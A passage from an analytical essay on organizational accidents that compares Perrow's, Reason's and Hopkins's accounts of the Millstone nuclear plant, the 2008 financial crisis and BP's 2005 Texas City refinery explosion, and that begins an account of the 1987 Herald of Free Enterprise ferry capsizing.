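After the *Time* story, the NRC became much tougher. In 1997 it had thirteen plants on its list for extra scrutiny and was closing reactors, and the operators' profits fell. Senator Pete Domenici, who headed the subcommittee that controlled the agency's budget, commissioned a report from a consulting group that the nuclear industry also used. Based on the report, he declared that the NRC could manage with $90 million less and 700 fewer employees. The tougher inspections ended soon afterward. The nuclear engineer David Lochbaum told a reporter that the NRC was as good a regulator as Congress permitted it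 to be.

*Time* also alleged that the industry vetoed nominees to the commission and rewarded friendly officials with jobs. Perrow had heard the same from a former NRC executive but knew of no proof.

The NRC's conduct at Millstone was more mixed than the word "captured" suggests. The agency saw most of the problems, said so, and kept the reactors closed for years when it finally acted. Some of its lapses, such as inspectors not knowing the plant's license, look like ordinary incompetence. But for a decade it relied on fines the company could easily afford, and it let Northeast buy Seabrook even though one official feared the "Millstone virus" would spread there. The Domenici episode is better evidence of power, because the agency was doing its job and stopped after a threat to its budget.

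Understanding Society's *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* points out that Perrow explains regulators' failures mainly by interests, influence and power, with only a small part for complexity and tight coupling, the ideas that made him famous. A companion essay, *Regulatory thrombosis*, adds that France and Germany seem to regulate dangerous industries better, so the failures he describes stem from American politics rather than from large organizations in general and may not be inevitable.

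### Three sources of failure, and what to do about them

In his last chapter, Perrow distinguishes executive failure from organizational and regulatory failure. In an organizational failure, people do their jobs badly or lack the resources to do them well. In a regulatory failure, the rules are missing, weak or unenforced. One disaster can involve all three, and at Millstone the executives' choice caused much of what looked like organizational failure.

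Perrow expected only minimal improvements from trying to make organizations work better, which is what most safety consultants offer. Executive failure has an obvious remedy, replacing the executives, but company boards mostly choose people like themselves, and workers and neighbors get no vote. Perrow noted that the president and vice president of the Japanese company Tokyo Electric Power resigned after it admitted in 2002 that it had falsified reactor inspections, and he knew of nothing similar in the United States. The example became less encouraging after the 2011 disaster at Fukushima, a plant the same company owned, and Perrow later faulted the company for ignoring warnings beforehand.

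Perrow put more hope in regulation, backed by lawsuits when companies break the rules, but he expected all three kinds of reform to fall short. He mainly recommended making the targets smaller, with smaller amounts of dangerous material in one place, fewer people living near it, and smaller companies, so that any failure would do less damage. This remedy works whatever the executives' motives, so no one has to prove them.

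Reviewing the book in *Risky business* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2007), Lewis Branscomb agreed with the aim of shrinking the targets but saw no way to do it if executives have other priorities and governments won't regulate. He preferred to build trust between government and industry, and argued that well-run firms already work hard to avoid accidents that could put them out of business. Northeast is an awkward example for him because its trustees had a friendly meeting with the NRC and then approved deeper cuts.

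Branscomb's objection is still strong, especially for nuclear power. Perrow concedes that a reactor cannot be made small enough to be harmless and that society has to rely on regulation by an agency he has just shown backing down. He suggests breaking up the industry so that it has fewer allies in Congress, but that would also require Congress to act. At Millstone, much of the pressure that finally worked came instead from a state commission that controlled prices, ten customers who went to court, and an engineer who kept raising the issue.

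## The 2008 financial crisis: the system or the people running it?

In 2010 Perrow made much the same accusation against the leaders of American finance as he had against Northeast's executives. Other scholars had used his theory of normal accidents to explain the 2008 financial crisis, and he replied that it did not fit. Both arguments appeared in *Markets on Trial*, a collection of essays on the crisis.

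### How the losses spread

A lender who keeps a mortgage loses money if the borrower stops paying, and so has a reason to check whether the borrower can pay. Before the crisis, many American lenders sold their mortgages instead. Investment banks bought the mortgages, pooled them, and sold investors securities that paid out as the homeowners paid. The banks divided each pool into layers, with the lowest layer taking the first losses and the top layer the last. Rating agencies, which the banks paid, gave the top layers their best grade, triple-A. Banks then pooled layers from many securities and divided them again, creating collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs.

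The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, found in its January 2011 report that everyone in this chain expected to pass the risk to the next buyer. Much of it instead ended up in a few very large firms. The insurer AIG had sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay the buyer if a security fails, without having to set money aside to honor them. Banks also created "synthetic" CDOs, which were bets on how existing securities would perform and held no mortgages. Several bets could depend on one security, so the same defaults could cause losses many times over.

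The big investment banks had very little money of their own to absorb losses. If a bank has one dollar of its own for every forty dollars of assets, a 2.5 percent fall in their value ruins it. These banks also borrowed huge sums overnight and had to renew the loans every day. When house prices fell and homeowners defaulted, outsiders could not tell which firms held the bad securities, and credit dried up. Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and the government rescued AIG because it feared that AIG's collapse would bring down other firms.

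### A normal accident?

The crisis looks very much like a system accident. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Innovating Our Way to a Meltdown* made an early case for that view. It argued that defaults in a small corner of the American mortgage market could destroy banks on two continents because several innovations had interacted, each introduced by people who were only trying to do their jobs better. These innovations included the subprime mortgage (a loan to a borrower with poor credit), new ways to lend people their down payments, and new ways to price mortgage securities.

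In *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, Palmer and Maher (2010) treat the unusually high number of mortgage defaults as the component failure. The defaults came when interest rates were low and government policy encouraged loans to less creditworthy households. Because the financial sector was complex and tightly coupled, they set off interactions that neither financial elites nor officials were equipped to control.

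Donald Palmer and Michael Maher, management professors at the University of California, Davis, consider how deliberate choices and wrongdoing affected both the design of the system and the course of the meltdown. In their wider work, which UC Davis' *Organizational Crime* summarizes, they argue that people often do wrong mindlessly, following rules and hierarchies without weighing costs and benefits. A trader could therefore help cause a disaster without choosing to do so.

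They conclude that only a fundamental restructuring, to make finance less complex and less tightly coupled, would prevent similar crises, and they expect powerful actors to obstruct it to protect their interests. Another obstacle, in their view, is that it is difficult to label the people responsible as wrongdoers, presumably because it is easier to win support for action against a culprit than against a structure.

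### Perrow's answer

In *The meltdown was not an accident*, Perrow (2010) agreed that the financial system was complex and tightly coupled, but denied that this had caused the crisis. He argued that key people knew they were exposing their firms, their clients and society to great risks. In his view, complexity and coupling only helped them deceive others and made the consequences more extensive.

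Perrow's evidence was a decade of deregulation, the conduct of legislators, regulators and firms, and the many warnings, and he called it anecdotal. In 2012 he listed the sources of the warnings: risk assessors inside the firms, government agencies, investors such as Warren Buffett, thousands of press articles, and some hedge funds that had bet on a collapse. He added that just before the crash, Goldman Sachs was betting against loans it was selling to its own clients.

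Perrow's other target was neoinstitutional theory, a school of sociology that explains behavior by shared beliefs and imitation. One chapter of *Markets on Trial* uses it to explain how banks came to treat subprime securities as normal business. Regulators were largely absent, competitors copied one another, and the leading firms dealt mostly with each other and drew false lessons from early success. The school calls organizations growing alike "isomorphism", and the chapter calls this case "terminal isomorphism" because the firms grew alike in a way that ruined them.

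Perrow objected that such accounts turn elites into victims. He accepted that ideology can influence a firm's employees and the public, but he thought financial elites had crafted this ideology for their own ends, aware of the harm it could do. This goes further than his complaint that Vaughan had substituted culture for power, because here he said powerful people had made the culture. CISAC's *Markets, Information, and the Spreading of Risks* (2010), a summary of a talk he gave at Stanford that April, is milder and calls explanations from structure and culture "valuable but incomplete".

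### What the executives knew

Executives could know that a loan was bad without knowing that it would bring down a bank or an economy, but the evidence that they knew they were endangering their clients is strong. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that major firms tested samples of the loans they were buying and learned that many failed the firms' own standards. The firms sold the resulting securities anyway, and the many prospectuses the Commission reviewed left out the test results.

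There is also some evidence that executives knew they were endangering their own firms. In September 2004 executives at Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, recognized that many of its loans could have "catastrophic consequences". Within a year they noted that some could bring "financial and reputational catastrophe" on the company itself, but they kept lending. This evidence comes close to meeting the test of executive failure that Millstone suggested.

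Elsewhere the Commission found ignorance among senior executives. AIG's senior managers did not understand the terms and risks of the swaps their company had sold. Senior managers at Merrill Lynch were surprised to learn how many supposedly safe mortgage securities it held. Citigroup's chief executive testified that even many billions of dollars in highly rated securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". Executives facing an inquiry have good reason to plead ignorance, but Merrill Lynch kept its securities and lost billions on them, which is hard to explain if its leaders expected the securities to fail.

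Hardly anyone seems to have foreseen the danger to society. In the summer of 2007 Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, assured the public that the trouble in subprime mortgages would be contained. When hedge funds belonging to the bank Bear Stearns collapsed that June, the prevailing view at the Federal Reserve was that the funds were "relatively unique". Palmer and Maher argue that officials could not see how the firms' losses were connected. This explains the officials' mistake better than greed does, since they did not earn bonuses from mortgage securities.

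The Commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable. Three of its dissenting members complained that the majority had listed everything that went wrong instead of identifying causes, according to CNNMoney's *Financial crisis was avoidable* (2011). Perrow had long made a similar objection, that accident investigators rarely look at places where the same conditions led to no accident. In The American Interest's *Toolbox Constructive Dialogue* (2011), a former member of the Commission's staff describes comparing four financial firms that withstood the crisis with eight that did not. All twelve faced the same crisis, so their managers' choices probably affected which of them failed, but the comparison doesn't show that better managers could have prevented the panic.

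### Did they lose their own money?

An executive who expected the firm to collapse would have sold its shares. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, examined the chief executives of 95 banks and other financial firms. At the end of 2006 their shares and options were worth $88 million on average, more than ten times a year's pay. They did not sell out before the crash, and there is no sign in the records that they had hedged against one. Between the end of 2006 and the end of 2008 they lost an average of $31 million on their shares, though the median loss was only $5 million. Banks whose chief executives held more valuable stakes did worse. An essay from the Hoover Institution also concludes, from the firms' own losses, that executives did not expect the collapse, and blames self-deception rather than willfulness.

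The picture changes over a longer period. Measured from the peak share price, the heads of Bear Stearns and Lehman each lost more than $900 million on paper. But Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, added up what the five top executives at each bank had taken out since 2000, in 2009 dollars:

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
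| Sales of shares and options | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Holdings left after the collapse | $29 million | Nothing |
| Minus holdings at the start | $798 million | $601 million |
| Net gain | $664 million | $413 million |

Shareholders who kept their shares throughout lost most of their money. Because the executives kept so many of their own shares, Bebchuk and colleagues don't think they saw the 2008 collapse coming. But they argue that being able to cash out on short-term results gave the executives a reason to accept a greater risk of large losses later.

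Bhagat and Bolton (2011), in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, show how this could work. In their example, a trading strategy has six equally likely results each year. Five are gains of $500 million and the sixth is a loss of $5 billion, so the strategy loses about $417 million a year on average. If investors think the worst result is a loss of only $1 billion, they expect an average gain of $250 million, and the share price rises. The chief executive knows how large the loss could be and can sell shares at the higher price before it happens. The chance of a good first year is five in six, and the chance of three good years in a row is 58 percent.

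At the 14 large institutions Bhagat and Bolton studied, chief executives sold about 100 times as much of their own company's stock, by value, as they bought on the open market. *Another CEO scandal*, in Maclean's, reports that their gains exceeded their 2008 losses by $649 million. Bhagat and Bolton conclude that pay encouraged excessive risks. But the figures do not show that the chief executives knew how bad the risks were. Executives receive part of their pay in shares, so they naturally sell far more than they buy, and one with complete faith in the bank might still sell some each year to diversify.

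In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) picked traders and other mid-level managers who dealt in mortgage securities from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference, and traced the homes these people had bought and sold. Anyone who expected a crash should at least have avoided buying a second home or moving to a more expensive one between 2004 and 2006. The managers made both kinds of purchase, and did worse on their homes than two comparison groups, lawyers and stock analysts.

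Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) calls the premise "somewhat flimsy", and the behavior its title describes is a good reason to doubt it. Cheng and colleagues also concede that they could not see the managers' other investments or isolate the managers' views of the subprime market. These managers were also not the elites whom Perrow accused. But if people on Wall Street widely expected a crash, it is odd that those who handled the mortgages were buying second homes.

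### The danger of hindsight

Perrow's case depends heavily on warnings, a kind of evidence he had objected to when critics brought up the unheeded memo before Three Mile Island. Like that memo, the articles about house prices may stand out only in hindsight. To judge what they should have meant to a banker in 2005, we would also need to count the articles that predicted disasters that never happened.

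Without some safeguard, the claim that "the executives knew" could be made about almost any disaster, since somebody has nearly always given a warning. The Countrywide statements are good evidence because the executives made them about their own loans, before anyone knew the outcome. Buffett's warnings are weaker evidence because a banker could have heard them and honestly thought Buffett was wrong. Perrow might answer that people with so much at stake had a duty to find out. That may be fair, but it is a charge of negligence, and Perrow had made the more serious charge that they knew.

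Many cases probably fall between the two. According to the Commission, firms knew that some of the mortgage securities they traded were defective, and they had not examined or "did not care to examine" others. A banker who did not care to look may have sensed that looking would be expensive, but we cannot tell whether that was so from a record of share sales or a list of warnings.

### Who built the structure?

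Perrow disagrees with Palmer and Maher partly over what counts as a normal accident. His later definition requires that everyone try very hard to be safe, which rules out the mortgage business. Palmer and Maher look for complexity, tight coupling and a failure that spreads uncontrollably, all of which they can find while accepting that some people lied.

The two explanations also fit together, because people with power had made the system complex and tightly coupled. *The Global Crisis of 2007–2009*, another chapter that calls the crisis a normal accident, traces both properties in the United States to political, regulatory and business decisions of the 1990s. In 1999 the government let commercial and investment banking combine in one firm, removing a barrier that dated from the Depression. A law passed in 2000 banned federal and state regulation of privately traded derivatives such as credit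 default swaps, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission considered this ban a key turning point. The Commission also found that the financial industry, which spent billions of dollars on lobbying, had played a key part in weakening the rules. By 2005 the ten largest commercial banks held 55 percent of the industry's assets, more than double the share in 1990.

The financial industry's efforts to keep regulators away support Perrow's 1984 claim that people with power decide which risky systems exist, even if no banker foresaw the crash. They also weaken the excuse that nobody could see how the firms were connected. But bankers could have wanted fewer rules without expecting disaster. The Commission also describes a widely accepted faith that markets correct themselves. To show that elites knowingly crafted a harmful ideology, Perrow would need evidence that the bankers who promoted this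 faith did not share it.

The explanations differ on what would have happened with more scrupulous people in charge. Perrow's account implies that such people could have heeded the warnings and avoided the crisis. On Palmer and Maher's account, the same structure would still have been dangerous, and some other failure might have caused it to collapse later.

The two accounts differ less in their practical consequences. Perrow wanted smaller, more separate firms so that a failure in one would not spread, and Palmer and Maher recommend a similar restructuring. They were right to expect obstacles. In 2011 the Commission reported that American finance was more concentrated than ever in a few large institutions.

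## BP Texas City, 2005: Reason's trade-off between production and protection

Bankers who took large risks before 2008 could collect bonuses for years before the losses came. James Reason had described a similar problem in industry in 1990. He wrote that every organization must divide limited money, equipment, people and time between production and safety. He thought the two goals were clearly compatible in the long term, but that resources given to one could harm the other in the short term.

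Reason expected managers to settle most conflicts between production and protection in favor of production. Spending on production has fairly predictable results that managers see quickly. When spending on safety works, accidents don't happen, but a badly protected plant may also go years without one. Information about safety is mostly bad news, comes irregularly and is often misleading, and managers may find it persuasive only after a major accident.

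In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), Reason plotted protection against production. A company that spends far more on protection than its output can support goes bankrupt, and one that spends far too little heads for catastrophe. He traced an imaginary company's path between these two extremes. After some years without an accident, its managers use up part of the safety margin to produce more. A minor accident frightens them into restoring it, but the fright wears off and they cut into the margin again, until there is a catastrophe. Safer equipment can make this worse. His examples include the Davy lamp, which miners could carry into gas without igniting it. Mine owners used it to send miners into places that had been too dangerous to work, and explosions became more common.

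In Reason's account of accidents, nobody sets out to endanger anyone. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery is a good test of that account because investigators used his ideas to explain it and also recovered the budgets, bonus rules and internal warnings.

### Overfilling the tower

BP, the British oil company, acquired the Texas City refinery when it merged with Amoco in 1999. It was BP's largest refinery, and 23 workers had died there in thirty years. On 23 March 2005 an explosion killed 15 more and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) is the fullest account, based on 370 interviews and more than 30,000 documents.

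After a month of maintenance, operators were restarting a unit that raises the octane of gasoline. The unit included a 170-foot tower that separated light hydrocarbons from heavy ones, and liquid should have filled only the bottom few feet. The night crew filled it past the top of its gauge, which covered only the lowest nine feet, and then stopped. One high-level alarm sounded and stayed on, but the backup alarm never sounded. The operator who had done the filling went home early, and the log entry for the day crew recorded only that some liquid had gone into the unit.

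The day operator resumed pumping liquid into the tower at 9:51 a.m. but left the outlet valve closed because he believed his instructions were to send no heavy product to storage. The tower filled for more than three hours without draining. The gauge showed the level falling. At 1:04 p.m. it read 7.9 feet, when the liquid stood at 158 feet. Workers could not check the level by eye because the tower's sight glass had been unreadable for years.

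Liquid spilled into a pipe at the top, and its weight forced open three relief valves lower down. The valves discharged into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch such releases. The drum soon overflowed through a stack open to the air. A more modern system would have held the liquid in a larger drum and burned the vapor in a flare. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, told Congress that nearly a full tanker truck's worth of gasoline rained down in under two minutes (Merritt (2007), in *Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt*). An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapor.

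All fifteen people killed were contractors working in or around office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum. Most of the people killed or injured did not need to be near the unit during a startup, but nobody had moved them away.

The operators made their mistakes in poor working conditions. They had probably worked twelve-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. One person in the control room was watching three units. The only supervisor on duty that day who knew the unit left mid-morning for a family emergency, and BP did not replace him. Supervisors had known that the gauge needed repair but had put it off because the maintenance schedule left no time.

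Misleading instruments confused the operators at both Texas City and Three Mile Island, but Texas City was a component failure accident. In the previous five years, the liquid level had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups. There had also been eight earlier serious releases from the stack. In 1997, after an explosion at Milford Haven in Wales, British regulators had recommended an automatic cutoff to prevent overfilling.

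### Savings ordered from above

Between 1992 and 1999, mostly under Amoco, the refinery's fixed costs fell by 52 percent and its maintenance spending by 41 percent. In 1999 BP's chief executive told the merged company's businesses to cut their cash costs by at least another 25 percent by 2001. The head of refining told his managers that this was closer to an order than a loose target. The manager of one refinery thought the cut was unsafe and refused to make it in full. Texas City came close to meeting the target, partly by cutting inspectors, maintenance staff, training and fire drills.

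Some of these savings were directly relevant to the explosion. The central training department shrank from 28 people to eight, and operators had no simulator on which to practice handling a startup that went wrong. According to Merritt, BP removed one of two control-room operators in 1999 and gave the remaining operator a third unit to watch in 2001.

Amoco and BP also had several chances to replace the blowdown drum. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, cited a similar system at the refinery as unsafe in 1992, then withdrew the citation in a settlement. Amoco rejected a $400 million project that would have removed all such stacks. In 2002 engineers designing a flare for a neighboring unit asked whether to make its pipe big enough to serve this unit too. A smaller pipe would save $150,000, and the refinery's manager told them to keep to the approved project and "bank the savings in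 99.999 percent of the cases". Merritt testified that a flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe.

The bonus plan also favored cost cutting. Half of a bonus at Texas City depended on "cost leadership" and a tenth on safety, which BP measured only by the rate of recordable injuries. BP's version of that rate counted a death the same as any other injury.

BP disputed that its budget cuts had harmed safety. A spokesman pointed out that the company's own investigation had not named funding decisions as root causes, according to EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast*. A second inquiry, which BP paid for on the Chemical Safety Board's recommendation, was more critical. Former secretary of state James Baker chaired it, and its members included Nancy Leveson, one of Perrow's critics. Its charter ruled out assigning blame. The BP U.S. Refineries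 Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) criticized BP's short-term focus but said it lacked the information to conclude whether the company had ever intentionally withheld money from safety to cut costs.

### Reason's reading

Reason could explain most of this without assuming that anyone accepted the danger. Decisions made years earlier had left latent conditions throughout the plant, and an ordinary mistake at a valve triggered the accident. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board took the same view, using his term "organizational accident" and citing his work on safety culture.

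Reason could also explain how the executives misread the danger. The injury rate was improving, but it mostly reflects slips, falls and vehicle accidents and is a poor guide to whether a tower is likely to overflow. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told the head of refining that the rate was the "best ever". A vice president for safety later said that executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but decided not to because injuries were down. In 1990 Reason had called accident and injury reports the minimum that a safety system needs, and warned that they usually come too late to prevent much. He had also warned that managers faced with a poor safety record tend to blame careless workers. In 2001 managers at Texas City attributed 90 percent of injuries to unsafe acts. After three deaths in 2004, their main response was to demand that people follow the rules.

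In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the 1997 chapter discussed earlier, Reason recommended the kind of "just culture" that many hospitals have adopted, which does not punish people who report honest mistakes. In 2004 Texas City introduced a "Just Culture" policy, and the head of the refinery stepped up punishment to create a "culture of discipline". The following March, the refinery's safety plan listed "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" as a key risk. Reason can hardly be responsible for this, since he wanted the people who collect reports kept apart from those who punish. But managers decided which violations to punish, as they did in the hospitals, and this made his idea easy to misuse.

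### Perrow's reading

The test for executive failure that Millstone suggested, which turns mainly on who decided and what they knew, produces a less forgiving account.

Senior executives decided on the cuts. The chief executive set the first target, and BP's refining executives issued a second 25 percent "challenge" for the 2005 budget. The head of the refinery told them the cut was too deep, and got less than half of the money restored.

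Executives in London had been warned by 2002, when they saw a study that found "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident". A senior refining executive asked how the site had got into "such a poor state", and a second study attributed this to a decade of reduced maintenance. That October the same executive's office declared refining to be in financial "crisis mode". Two years later, the head of refining and other senior executives saw a presentation with photographs of workers who had died. In January 2005 consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The refinery's safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

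It is less certain how much the executives knew. The annual report that reached the chief executive described "real advancements" in safety in 2004 and left out that year's three deaths, so he may have known less than the refining executives under him, who had been told a good deal. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told the head of refining that, where possible, they would rely on people and procedures instead of new equipment. They wrote that this would save capital but leave staff working within a "shrinking margin for human error". They named risks to legal compliance and operating costs but did not mention the risk to lives.

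After the explosion, OSHA found 301 willful violations and fined BP $21 million, a civil penalty and the largest the agency had issued up to then. The agency had collected $77,860 from the refinery over the previous twenty years, during which ten workers had died there. In 2004 the refinery made more than $1 billion, the most in its history and more than any other BP refinery. Executives then raised its bonus scores, despite the deaths.

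This is a stronger case for executive failure than Challenger, because the people setting the budget had read that cuts were making the plant dangerous. But by 2004 an industry benchmark showed Texas City spending more on maintenance than refineries of similar size and complexity, so an executive could have believed that it had enough money and was spending it badly. Much of the spending went on breakdowns. The cuts that executives made after the clearest warnings also came too late to explain most of what went wrong in the tower. The missing flare and the smaller training department dated from earlier, when executives had less of the evidence. By 2005 they were taking a known risk with the refinery, but it is harder to show that they had knowingly created the conditions that killed the fifteen contractors.

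### Whose bankruptcy, whose catastrophe?

Reason's trade-off gives "the organization" a single set of goals and weighs bankruptcy against catastrophe as if both happened to the same people. More evidence about BP would not solve this problem. Bankruptcy mainly hurts a company's owners and employees, while a catastrophe may hurt contractors in a trailer, who had no say in the budget and no share in the savings. The Davy lamp shows this even more plainly, since the owners got the extra coal while the miners were in the explosions. Dekker and Nyce cite Antonsen's similar complaint that safety research, by leaving out power, makes organizations look unrealistically harmonious. The trade-off is depoliticized in the sense that it presents a conflict between people as a problem of balance for a manager.

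In an invented example, a company can save $20 million a year by cutting maintenance at a plant. The cut adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster costing $6 billion. The company would pay $1 billion of that, and workers, neighbors and taxpayers would bear the other $5 billion.

The added risk costs everyone together an average of 0.005 × $6 billion, or $30 million a year. The company bears only $5 million of that, so it still gains $15 million a year by making the cut. Other people lose $25 million, which leaves everyone together $10 million a year worse off.

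The result depends on how much danger the cut adds:

| Added chance of disaster per year | Company | Other people | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | +$18 million | –$10 million | +$8 million |
| 0.5 points | +$15 million | –$25 million | –$10 million |
| 3 points | –$10 million | –$150 million | –$160 million |

Above two points, the cut costs the company more than it saves. A company that makes it anyway has misjudged the danger, and Reason's remedies, such as better information and managers who listen to it, should help. Below about a third of a point, the saving is larger than the expected harm to everyone, although other people still bear most of the risk. Between those figures, the company gains from a cut that is harmful overall. Perfect information would not stop it, because the cut is in the company's interest. Reason's assurance that production and safety are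 compatible in the long term is then true of society as a whole but not of the company.

The company would not learn otherwise from experience. Adding half a percentage point to the annual risk of disaster means one additional disaster every 200 years on average. If a manager makes the cut and leaves after three years, there is a 98.5 percent chance that it causes no disaster in that time. Texas City had nine plant managers between 1997 and the explosion. The consultants who surveyed the plant wrote that managers found it more acceptable to skimp on equipment because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch".

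The example does not prove that BP was in the middle range, because nobody knows how much each cut added to the danger. The explosion caused financial losses of more than $1.5 billion, and if BP bore most of them, the cuts may have cost even its shareholders more than they saved. That would support Reason, at least on the company's finances. It would not help the contractors, or show whether the cuts left the managers who collected the bonuses worse off.

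### How far upstream?

Reason has a good answer to part of this criticism. He traced latent failures mainly to senior decision makers, which at Texas City means BP's senior management in London. He also recognized commercial pressure. In *Engineering a Safety Culture* he described an ideal culture as one that keeps an organization moving toward safety whatever its leaders' personalities or "current commercial concerns", and admitted that this was hard to achieve.

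The head of the Texas City refinery commissioned the survey of its culture, accepted its findings and asked for more money. The consultants reported that a lack of resources undermined his strong commitment to safety. Even if a culture encourages people to report a broken gauge, somebody still has to pay for the repair. Reason may have expected too much of culture generally. He noted in the same chapter that a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident varied 42-fold between the world's airlines in 1995. He accepted that national and company resources played a part but thought differences in safety culture probably accounted for most of the gap, though he offered no calculation to separate the two.

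His other defense is that a search for causes has to stop somewhere. In principle, an investigator could trace any accident back through the company to the market, the political system and eventually the Big Bang. Reason argued for stopping roughly where the people running the organization can no longer change anything. Causes beyond that point also explain little about a particular accident, because every refinery in the United States faced competition and very few exploded. His later objection that such causes dilute accountability would apply at Texas City too, because blaming capitalism for the explosion would give BP's directors an excuse.

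This is a sensible rule against vague explanations, but it is less useful against Perrow. The budget target, the bonus formula and the decision about the flare all lay inside BP, and particular people could have changed them. The rule is a real limitation for questions of liability. In the invented example, the cut stops being profitable if the company has to pay more than $4 billion of the $6 billion. A legislature can make the company pay that much, which no plant manager can do. Whether a cause is too far upstream to fix depends on who is reading the report, and Reason was writing mostly for managers and regulators.

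### Hopkins on pay and structure

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has studied many industrial disasters, takes a position between the two. In *Failure to Learn* (2008), his book about Texas City, he puts much of the blame on BP's top management, including its cost cutting. But he focuses more on how the company was organized and what it paid people for than on whether executives knowingly chose danger. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board drew on his earlier work to argue that a company's culture follows from what its top managers focus on, measure and fund.

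Under Amoco, a central group for process safety (preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases) reported to a senior vice president. BP broke up this system after the merger and left most decisions to the refineries. Safety specialists then answered to managers who had financial targets to meet, and bad news sounded less serious by the time it reached senior management. Hopkins wants safety specialists to have their own line to the top of the company, and wants bonuses to reflect how well managers control major hazards, not just how many people trip or fall.

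Texas City provides some evidence that pay affects safety work. After incidents and audits, the refinery listed process safety problems to fix, and in 2002 it fixed 95 percent of them on schedule. In 2003 it dropped this measure from the bonus formula, and by 2004 the on-time rate was 79 percent. The process safety manager noticed the connection. Two years at one refinery cannot prove that the bonus change caused the decline, especially as money was also short, but the decline is in the direction Hopkins would predict.

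His approach doesn't require proof of what executives knew, because a badly designed bonus is dangerous whether its designers were greedy or mistaken. But somebody has to agree to the redesign, and at BP the refining executives in London approved the bonus payments. New measures can also go wrong. Merritt testified that maintenance staff at Texas City could close a job order without finishing the work, so a bonus for closing orders might have increased the number closed without increasing repairs.

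### Injuries and pressure from investors

Economists and accounting researchers have used injury records from many workplaces to study how often financial pressure makes work more dangerous, which a single refinery cannot show.

In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel matched OSHA's injury data for individual workplaces with stock analysts' profit forecasts for the companies that owned them. Companies that exactly meet or barely beat their forecasts are more likely than others to have strained to do so. Injury and illness rates were roughly 5 to 15 percent higher at these companies than at those that missed their forecasts or beat them comfortably. Caskey and Ozel linked the difference to heavier workloads and to cuts in the kinds of spending that include safety.

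The difference was larger where unions were weaker. This fits poorly with an account that treats the trade-off as a matter of managers' perceptions, since unions do less to help managers see danger than to make trouble for them if they ignore it. But unionized industries differ from others in many ways, and Caskey and Ozel inferred the pressure from the result because they could not observe anyone ordering a cut to meet a forecast.

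In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021), Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw found that workplace injury rates fell after private equity firms bought companies listed on the stock market. The rates fell by roughly 11 to 15 percent relative to similar workplaces that had not changed hands, and stayed lower. Private equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years, which might give them a reason to economize on safety.

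The two findings are compatible. A company that leaves the stock market no longer has quarterly forecasts to meet, and its new owners may invest in better equipment to raise its eventual sale price. Hausman's study of nuclear reactors also found no sign that more commercially driven owners were less safe. These findings count against the view that a stronger profit motive means more accidents. They fit better with the view that the danger depends on how soon owners want their money and whether accidents would cost them any of it.

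Both studies are limited because they measure everyday injuries, which are common enough to count. BP's executives made the mistake of relying on the same measure at Texas City. Between 2002 and 2004, while the refinery was heading for its best injury rate ever, the number of times material escaped from its pipes and vessels rose from 399 to 607 a year.

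## The Herald of Free Enterprise, 1987: safety crimes

BP accepted a $373 million fine in a deal that covered the Texas City explosion and some of its other failings. Nobody at the top of the company faced charges, as the British safety campaigner Holder points out in *Deadly oversight* (2024). The criminologists Steve Tombs and David Whyte regard such outcomes as normal. In *Safety Crimes* (2007), they argue that much of what safety researchers study as accidents is lawbreaking by employers. British prosecutors had tried to treat the 1987 capsizing of a car ferry, the Herald of Free Enterprise, as a crime by the employer.

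### Sailing with the doors open

The ferry left Zeebrugge in Belgium for Dover on the evening of 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open. Mr Justice Sheen, who led the official inquiry, found that the assistant bosun, Mark Stanley, should have closed them but was asleep in his cabin. The bosun had been the last man on the vehicle deck, but did not think closing the doors was part of his job. The chief officer was supposed to check, but he also had to be on the bridge for departure, and he left the deck believing he had seen Stanley on his way to the doors. Captain David Lewry could not see the doors from the bridge. The company ordered captains to assume the ship was ready for sea unless somebody reported a problem, and nobody did.

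The ship was also low at the bow. The ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach the upper vehicle deck at high tide, so the crew had filled ballast tanks at the front to lower the deck, and had not finished emptying them. Outside the harbor the ferry sped up, and its bow wave came in through the doors. The vehicle deck had no walls across it to hold the water back, so the water ran to one side and the ship rolled over within minutes. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (1987) gives the death toll as 193, five more than Sheen's report had confirmed.

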